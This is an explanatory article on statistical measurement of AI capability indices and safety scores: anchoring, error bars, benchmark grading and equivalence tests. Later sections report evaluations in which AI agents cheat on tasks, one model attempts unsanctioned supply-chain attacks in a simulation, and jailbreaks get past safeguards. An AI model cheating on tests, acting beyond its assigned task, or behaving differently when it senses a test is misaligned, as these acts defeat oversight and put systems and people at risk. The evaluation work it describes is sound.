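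Anthropic uses the index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. With a break in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, its models' growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. That factor doesn't depend on the scale's origin or unit, but it does depend on which benchmarks and models go into the fit. Breaks like this can also appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

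The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, fits the simplest version of IRT to results on individual tasks. CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to assess the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI scales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10.

| Model | CAISI's estimate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
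| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a task are 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. These differences have a meaning that ECI differences lack, because the unit is defined by odds rather than by a pair of models. The zero point is still a convention, and CAISI does not explain how it sets it in its description of the method.

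CAISI tests all the models itself with the same agent software and budgets, so most of the lab effect is the same for every model. The choice of benchmarks matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model seemed about as capable as US models released two months earlier. Using a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including non-public tests, CAISI estimated the lag at eight months.

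### Error bars that depend on the anchor

Suppose a fit gives models A, B and C the values 70, 75 and 78, each with an independent standard uncertainty of 2. If A is the anchor, set to 0, then B is at 5 and C is at 8. If B is the anchor instead, A is at −5 and C is at 3. C is 3 points above B either way.

The printed error bars do change. With A as the anchor, A's error bar is zero, and those of B and C are √(4 + 4), or 2.8, because they now include A's error. A reader who wants to compare B with C may combine the two bars as if they were independent:

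√(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0

The correct value is 2.8. A's error is in both numbers and cancels when the reader subtracts them.

| What is set to zero | Printed for A | Printed for B | Printed for C | B − C, bars treated as independent | B − C, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| B | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Average of the three | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

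In the last row, setting the average to zero makes the errors negatively correlated, so a reader who ignores the correlation will be too confident rather than too cautious.

With two anchors, the problem grows with distance from them. A model at ECI 160 is above GPT-5, the upper anchor, by half the gap between the anchors. If the raw capabilities have equal, independent errors σ, the variance factor from isotope calibration is 3.5, and the model's printed error is 1.87σ. Treating the printed errors of two models at 160 as independent gives an uncertainty of 2.65σ for their difference, but the correct figure is 1.41σ. Every model better than GPT-5 is beyond the upper anchor, so readers who check whether two intervals overlap will tend to miss real differences among the newest models.

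Whether two models' scores differ significantly can depend on the correlation between their errors, which CAISI does not publish. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 51 ± 54, which includes zero. A correlation of just 0.12 would narrow the interval to about ±51, making the difference borderline significant. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the reference model for comparing costs partly because the two models' scores were similar.

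The complete remedy is to publish the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. With A as the anchor, B and C each have a variance of 8 and their covariance is 4, so the variance of B − C is 8 + 8 − 2·4 = 8, which gives a standard error of 2.8. For 264 models, the table would have 34,716 covariances. A group with a Bayesian fit could instead publish the sets of plausible values. Readers could then subtract one model's value from another's in every set and see how much the difference varies.

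Quasi-variances are a more compact remedy, which the statisticians David Firth and Renée de Menezes described in 2004. They replace the matrix with one number q for each model, chosen so that for every pair

q(i) + q(j) ≈ variance of the difference between i and j

With three models the solution is exact:

q(A) = [v(AB) + v(AC) − v(BC)]/2

Here v(AB) is the variance of the difference between A and B. All three variances are 8 in the example, so each q is 4, and each model, including the anchor, gets an error bar of 2. Readers can then combine any two error bars as if they were independent, as most already do. With more than three models, the q values usually reproduce the variances of the differences only approximately, so the publisher should report the largest discrepancy.

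### Linking error

Refitting a scale with new data can also shift the whole scale slightly, a problem familiar from school testing. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds every few years and repeats some questions so that it can report all results on one scale. The difficulty of these questions can change between tests, for example because schools have started to teach a topic, so a different set of repeated questions would have placed the scale slightly higher or lower. The resulting uncertainty is called the linking error, and it is the same quantity as λ for two reference models.

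The OECD estimated the linking error between the 2015 and 2018 reading tests at 3.93 points, on a scale where the standard deviation among students was originally 100. If a country's average has a sampling error of 3 points in each year, the change between the years has a standard uncertainty of 4.2 points without the linking error and 5.8 with it. Testing more students reduces only the sampling error. The linking error doesn't affect comparisons between two countries in the same year, because it shifts both scores equally.

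A similar calculation applies to converting between two capability indices. Suppose four models have values on both a lab's internal index and a public one, and the internal values are higher by 8, 5, 2 and 5 points. The best conversion from the internal index to the public one subtracts the average gap, 5 points. Its standard error is 1.2 points, the standard deviation of the four gaps divided by √4. This assumes that both indices have the same unit and that the four models are typical of the rest. If the units differ, the conversion also needs a slope, and it becomes less certain for models much better than those four.

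Epoch AI refits the ECI to all the data whenever new results come in, so there is no separate linking step. Values can therefore shift slightly even for models with no new scores. To compare two models, a reader should take both values from the same version, not one printed in March and the other in November.

A model's place on a shared scale is less certain when it depends on few tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 on CAISI's scale for cyber capabilities using only one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, and gave it a wider interval than the other models. Even a wide interval may be too narrow if it reflects only the number of tasks, because a model can be unusually good or bad at writing exploits compared with other cyber work.

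The link may also have shifted. The joint assessment gives another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a score of 24% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. A change in the runs or the scoring could explain the difference.

### Scales fixed by human working time

An anchor doesn't have to be a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models against the time people need for a task. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in 2025. They had skilled people do a range of software tasks and recorded how long each task took. For each model, they then fitted a curve:

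P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is item response theory, except that the difficulty of each task, log t, is based on measured human time rather than other models' results. Adding or removing a model therefore doesn't change the rest of the scale, and the zero and the unit are no longer arbitrary.

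Time horizon estimates are very uncertain for the most capable models. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The model had solved most of the tasks, so few were left for finding where it starts to fail. The upper limit is 16 times the lower one, or four doublings. When the ECI was launched, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points. By that conversion, the interval is about 20 points wide, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

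The newest evaluations also rely on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this judgment primarily on a single task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. This claim is also relative, with Fable 5.1 as the reference model.

How long a task takes a human depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to resolve software issues. If the same ratio held for every task, a horizon of 14.5 contractor hours would be about 50 minutes to 3 hours of a maintainer's time. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

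If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's time horizon doubles, but the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. Someone comparing two models can therefore ignore the error, but someone who wants to know whether a model can do a day's work can't, because the horizon they rely on is twice as long as it should be. A time horizon is absolute in the sense that it needs no reference model, but it still depends on a reference group of people, and that group is uncertain.

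The joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes another scale with no reference model. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A completed attack is easy to interpret without comparing models, although the network has no active defenders. The average step is harder to interpret because the steps may not be equally difficult.

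Researchers can check model-based and human-based scales against each other. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and better than GPQA Diamond scores did (R² = 0.75). But METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the current versions is weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

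### What a joint fit needs

A joint fit can compare two models only if a chain of shared tests or shared models connects them. If lab A has tested only X and R1 on one benchmark, and lab B only Y and R2 on another, the fit can raise or lower the abilities of both of lab B's models and the difficulty of its benchmark by 10 points without changing any predicted score. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in developers' announcements were used by only one developer, so much of the overlap has to come from independent testers' results. For the ECI, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near the ends of the scale give little information about ability.

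When a model has scores on both the old and corrected versions of a FrontierMath test, the ECI uses only the corrected score. This avoids counting the model twice, but it also removes the overlap that most directly links the two versions, so they are linked through other benchmarks instead.

The fit also needs models that differ mainly in one general ability or, failing that, a balanced set of tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more coding tests would therefore favour Claude. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the ECI with nearly equal values. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports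 a 17-point gap between them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither model met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Results for each question make the fit much better. With benchmark totals, a question's influence depends on how the questions were grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the answers are the same. They used totals because those are the only published results for many benchmarks. CAISI has results for each task but still has to decide how much each domain counts, and it gives its five domains equal weight.

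Question-level results also make it possible to estimate a model's score when it has attempted only some of the questions. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on a set of hacking challenges from its results on a subset, using the fitted difficulties to adjust for which challenges it had attempted. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicted models' performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. NIST used a related method, which also estimates each question's difficulty, to estimate the generalized accuracy of 22 models on three benchmarks.

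Labs should publish which questions each model got right, along with the setup. Readers could then calculate the error correlation ρ between any two models, refit the scale with whichever anchor suits their comparison, and leave out questions that later turn out to be faulty or leaked. If a test has to stay secret, labs can publish the results under anonymous question numbers, as long as they all use the same numbers.

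## Safety claims made relative to another model

Safety scores can also be put on a shared scale, but a ranking often isn't enough. A regulator that limits violation rates needs to know a model's actual rate. Similarly, the safest of ten chatbots may still give dangerous advice too often for a hospital to offer it to patients.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has half the violation rate of the last one. If the last model's rate was 0.2%, the new model breaks the rules on 1 prompt in 1,000. If the last model's rate was 40%, the new model breaks them on 1 prompt in 5. The harm also depends on how much people use the model. If they send the new model four times as many prompts of the same kind as they sent the last one, the number of violations doubles in both cases.

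Yu and colleagues propose estimating how often a model fails in real use by multiplying the share of harmful prompts it fails to refuse by the share of real queries that ask for such content. The older model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts. Hate requests are also about three times as common as self-harm requests, so the estimates are roughly 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures per 100,000 queries. A ratio to a reference model can be used in this calculation only if the reference's own rate is also known.

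Comparing a new model with an earlier one can also mislead because the new one is more capable. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A new model that refuses as often as its predecessor may therefore still be more dangerous.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both absolute and relative scores. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends a chatbot single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and suicide. A group of fine-tuned AI models then classifies each answer as violating or not. The ratio of the chatbot's violation rate to a reference system's determines four of the five grades.

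| Grade | Condition | Violation rate if the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | Up to 1% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6% or more |

The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the higher of their violation rates, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible models score Good or better.

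The choice between those two models matters a lot. Gemma 2 9B is small and open enough to count as accessible, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists it as Very Good. Its violation rate was therefore at most half the reference's, so the reference rate must come from the second-best accessible model. If MLCommons had used the best one, every relative cut-off would have been at most half its current value. A chatbot that matched the current reference would have been graded Fair or Poor instead of Good.

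Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard. That gives developers a reason to keep improving their chatbots, but it makes grades from different years hard to compare. If the reference's rate falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2% drops from Good to Fair.

### False alarms from the grader

The largest source of error Ghosh and colleagues observed is the grader. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe answers. They argue that this matters much less for the grades, because the reference system's rate has the same bias.

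Whether that is right depends on the kind of error. Let p be the true violation rate, m the share of violations that the grader misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = p·(1 − m) + (1 − p)·f

Missed violations scale both rates by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, but false alarms add to both rates and don't cancel, as in the earlier example of 4% and 8%. The table shows how much false alarms change the ratio when f is 2% and m is zero.

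| True rates, chatbot and reference | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 0.25 (Very Good) | 0.29 (Very Good) |
| 0.5% and 2% | 0.25 (Very Good) | 0.63 (Good) |
| 8% and 2% | 4.0 (Poor) | 2.5 (Fair) |

In the second row, the grader measures 2.49% and 3.96%. The difference between the two rates barely changes, from 1.5 points to 1.47, but the chatbot drops a grade. In the third row, false alarms help a bad chatbot because they pull every ratio towards 1, which is in the middle of the Good band.

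The claim that shared bias largely cancels holds only when violation rates are well above the grader's false-alarm rate. It will become less true as chatbots get safer, unless the grader improves at least as fast.

A lab can correct the measured rate if it knows how often the grader is wrong:

p = (measured rate − f)/(1 − m − f)

To estimate f, people could check the grader's verdicts on 1,000 safe answers. If f is 2%, the estimate would have a standard uncertainty of 0.44 percentage points. That is negligible for a chatbot with a rate of 40% but nearly as large as the rate itself for a chatbot at 0.5%. f may also differ between chatbots, for instance if the grader tends to flag long refusals that describe the harmful request. That would bias even the difference between two chatbots' rates.

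If the grader wrongly flags more than 0.1% of safe answers, even a flawless chatbot will miss the Excellent grade unless human reviewers overturn the errors.

### Ratios of small counts

A ratio of two low violation rates is uncertain even with a perfect grader, because it is based on so few violations. Suppose a chatbot has 5 violations in 1,000 prompts and the reference has 20, for a ratio of 0.25. The relative uncertainties of the two counts are about 45% and 22%, which combine to 50% if the errors are independent. The simple formula for a ratio then gives a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.49, all of which is rated Very Good.

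With counts this small, the simple formula is a poor approximation. The ratio can't go below zero but can be far too high, so statisticians calculate the error of its logarithm instead. For k₁ violations in n₁ prompts and k₂ in n₂,

u(ln ratio) = √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂)

This gives 0.50 here, and the 95% range runs from 0.25/2.65 to 0.25 × 2.65, or about 0.09 to 0.66, so the chatbot's grade could be Very Good or Good. If both systems tend to fail on the same prompts, the range is narrower, as with any paired comparison.

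AILuminate's official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons, or an average of 1,000 for each hazard, so the example is realistic for a hazard grade. The overall grade is much more precise. If the model has 60 violations in 12,000 prompts and the reference model has 240, the ratio is again 0.25, but its range is only 0.19 to 0.33.

### Later versions of AILuminate

Version 1.1 added French, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, and the family has since grown to cover 109 models and include a test in Chinese, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons also has a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in early 2026, but its overview of the benchmarks lists only version 0.5, with the same grading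 scale. The draft's grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions, according to an MLCommons FAQ.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the grade boundaries as percentages, so readers can work out the reference's violation rate. The upper limit for Very Good, the second-highest grade, is 7.7%, or half the reference's rate of 15.4%. A system can earn that grade while breaking the rules on 1 prompt in 13. None of the 39 systems did that well under attack, and 35 of them received a lower grade under attack than without it.

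A practice version of the Chinese test has even stranger boundaries. For questions about weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* sets the limit for Very Good at 29.8%, which implies a reference that violates on about 60% of prompts. A Poor grade would require three times that rate, or about 180%, so a chatbot that gave a violating answer to every prompt would be graded Fair. False alarms may explain part of the reference's high rate, and this version is only a draft, but any relative scale has this problem if its reference is unsafe enough.

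The jailbreak test also has a relative score that uses each system as its own reference. MLCommons calls it the Resilience Gap and defines it as the share of non-violating answers without an attack minus the share under attack. Because the same graders produce both shares, much of the error from a constant false-alarm rate cancels. But a system that goes from 50% violations to 55% has a gap of 5 points, while one that goes from 1% to 10% has a gap of 9. The first system is much less safe despite its smaller gap, so the gap is useful only when reported with both rates.

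### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

European regulation also has a form of relative safety claim. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the Code's date as 10 July 2025 and says that developers who sign it can use it to show compliance.

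The Code lets a developer do less for a new model that is as safe as a "safe reference model" (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). A model can serve as a reference for a given risk only if it was on the market before the Code came out or has passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the model in detail and have no other reason to think that the risk is unacceptable. The Code presumes that developers know their own models in detail.

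A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on light-weight benchmarks, both for general capability and for the capabilities behind the risk, are all equal to or lower than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

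For such a model, the developer needs no independent external evaluation and doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a lab that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the lab can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it doesn't have to repeat everything for them.

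This relative claim is better supported than "safer than our last model", because the reference model normally has to pass an absolute assessment first. Models on the market before July 2025 are an exception.

The benchmark condition needs some tolerance. If two models are equally capable, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test, so on ten tests with independent errors, the new model would score at or below the reference on all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. But the Code does not specify how many points are negligible. It allows developers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error.

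### What it takes to show equivalence

A developer who runs both models on a small benchmark and finds no statistically significant difference cannot conclude that they are equivalent. Suppose both models answer about half the questions correctly on a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, with an error correlation ρ of 0.5. The difference between their scores then has a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points. If the new model is really 5 points more capable, a one-sided test at the 5% level will miss this about 60% of the time, and more often on a smaller benchmark.

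An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The developer first fixes the largest increase it would accept, then has to show that the true increase is smaller. With 95% confidence, that requires

measured difference + 1.645·u(difference) < accepted increase

Even if the two models score the same on the 198 questions, the left side is 5.8 points. Under the same assumptions as before, the table shows how many questions a developer needs for an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal.

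| Accepted increase | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 15,500 |

Most benchmarks are thus too imprecise to verify a tolerance of 1 point, unless the developer runs each question many times or pools several tests. Applying the Code's safety margin in this way would require a developer with less data to show a lower measured score.

Equal scores can also mislead in ways that more questions won't fix. If both models score 98%, the benchmark is too easy to show which is more capable. Because lower capability scores count as safer under the Code, a harness that suits the reference model better than the new one makes it easier for the new model to qualify. This is partly why the Code calls for strong efforts to bring out a model's full abilities.

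If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a new danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

### Tolerances that add up

Small tolerances can add up over successive releases. Suppose a lab allows each release a violation rate up to 1 percentage point higher than that of the release before. After six releases, the rate can rise from 2% to 8%, although the lab never broke its rule. The rate can rise faster if the limit is a ratio. If each release may have up to 1.5 times as many violations as the one before, which is the upper end of AILuminate's Good band, the rate can grow over six releases by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, from 2% to about 23%.

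This is the worst case, because the changes partly offset each other if some releases are better and others worse. But safety measures often cost money or make a model less helpful, so a lab has some reason to use up whatever tolerance it has.

Drug regulators face this problem in non-inferiority trials, in which a company has to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. If the first drug prevents 16 deaths per 1,000 patients and each later drug has to keep at least half of its predecessor's effect, the fourth successor may prevent only 1. Statisticians call this biocreep. The usual protection is to compare new drugs with the best established treatment, not simply the latest one, and to base the margin on how much better that treatment was than a placebo.

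The equivalent for AI is to compare every release with the same original model, or with a fixed limit. Using the same original model also keeps measurement errors from adding up, as they do when a lab sums each release's lead over the previous one. The lab has to keep the original model available and retest it in the current setup.

The Code of Practice seems to prevent most of this drift. A model exempted from part of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" has not completed the full process, so on a plain reading it can't be the reference for the next model, which must be compared with a fully assessed model instead.

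### The price of an absolute limit

An absolute limit avoids accumulating tolerances, and a reader can apply it to models from any lab without a link between reference models. But testing a model against a low limit takes many prompts. If a model's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no violations in 3,000 prompts therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million prompts with no violations.

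AILuminate's bar for Excellent looks weaker once measurement error is taken into account. A system with 12 violations on 12,000 prompts has a measured rate of 0.1%, but its true rate could be as high as 0.16% at the same level of confidence. To show that its true rate is below 0.1%, it could have at most 6 violations.

A relative claim doesn't avoid this problem. If neither the new model nor the reference has any violations, their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the new model has 1 violation and the reference has 2, the ratio is 0.5, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 5.5.

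The absolute rate also includes the whole lab effect, which would partly cancel in a comparison. The strength of the attacks alone can greatly change the absolute rate. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by the company PRISM Eval in which automatic rewriting raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A limit of 1% means little unless it is stated with the prompts, the number of attempts and the grader.

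Some testers state the limits of their measurements. When NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating by AI agents, it described its counts as detections by its current tool, not an "absolute claim" about any model. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit, but not that it stays under one.

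It was also enough for a finding that needs no reference model. All five frontier models in those tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the institute had reported only which models cheated less than others, readers could have assumed the best one was safe.

### Earlier models as the yardstick

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that Astra attempted attacks outside its assigned task more often than OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had another AI model simulate the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

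Comparing models suits this kind of test because the simulation's quirks affect all three, which makes a change from one model to the next more informative than the absolute rate. The absolute rate in a simulation without classifiers does not estimate how often the released product would attack anything. Some quirks may still affect the models unequally. If Astra noticed more often than Sol that the environment was fake, part of the difference between them could come from that.

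Comparing against an earlier model works well here as a warning that something got worse, but it would be a poor basis for reassurance. If Astra had attacked less often than Sol, readers would still have needed the attack rates themselves, and evidence about the classifiers, to judge whether Astra was safe enough to release.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Most public safety data on AI models comes from their developers' own tests (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched an alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which it reports absolute rates for models from many labs. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

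One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages the results.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Because the same company tested all the models, readers can compare any two directly, without a reference model. Journalists did so immediately. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) summarized the results by saying that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

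The low rates are based on very few instances of cheating. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model would score 0.8%, as Astra did, if it cheated in one of five runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If we treat the scenarios as a sample of possible tasks, the standard error in that case would be 0.8 points, so the result doesn't establish that Astra cheats less than 1% of the time.

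Fable's standard error is about 1.6 points if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in five scenarios, but about 4 points if it cheated in every run of one scenario. It would therefore be rash to say that Fable cheated five times as much as Astra. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7, however, is far too large for sampling error to explain.

The tracker's figures for chemical weapons are another reason to publish the rates. They put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, so Neon's safeguards are about four times as likely to fail. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon, a ratio of only 1.3. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the failure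 rate per attempt to about 0.01%, and a tester would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to confirm it.
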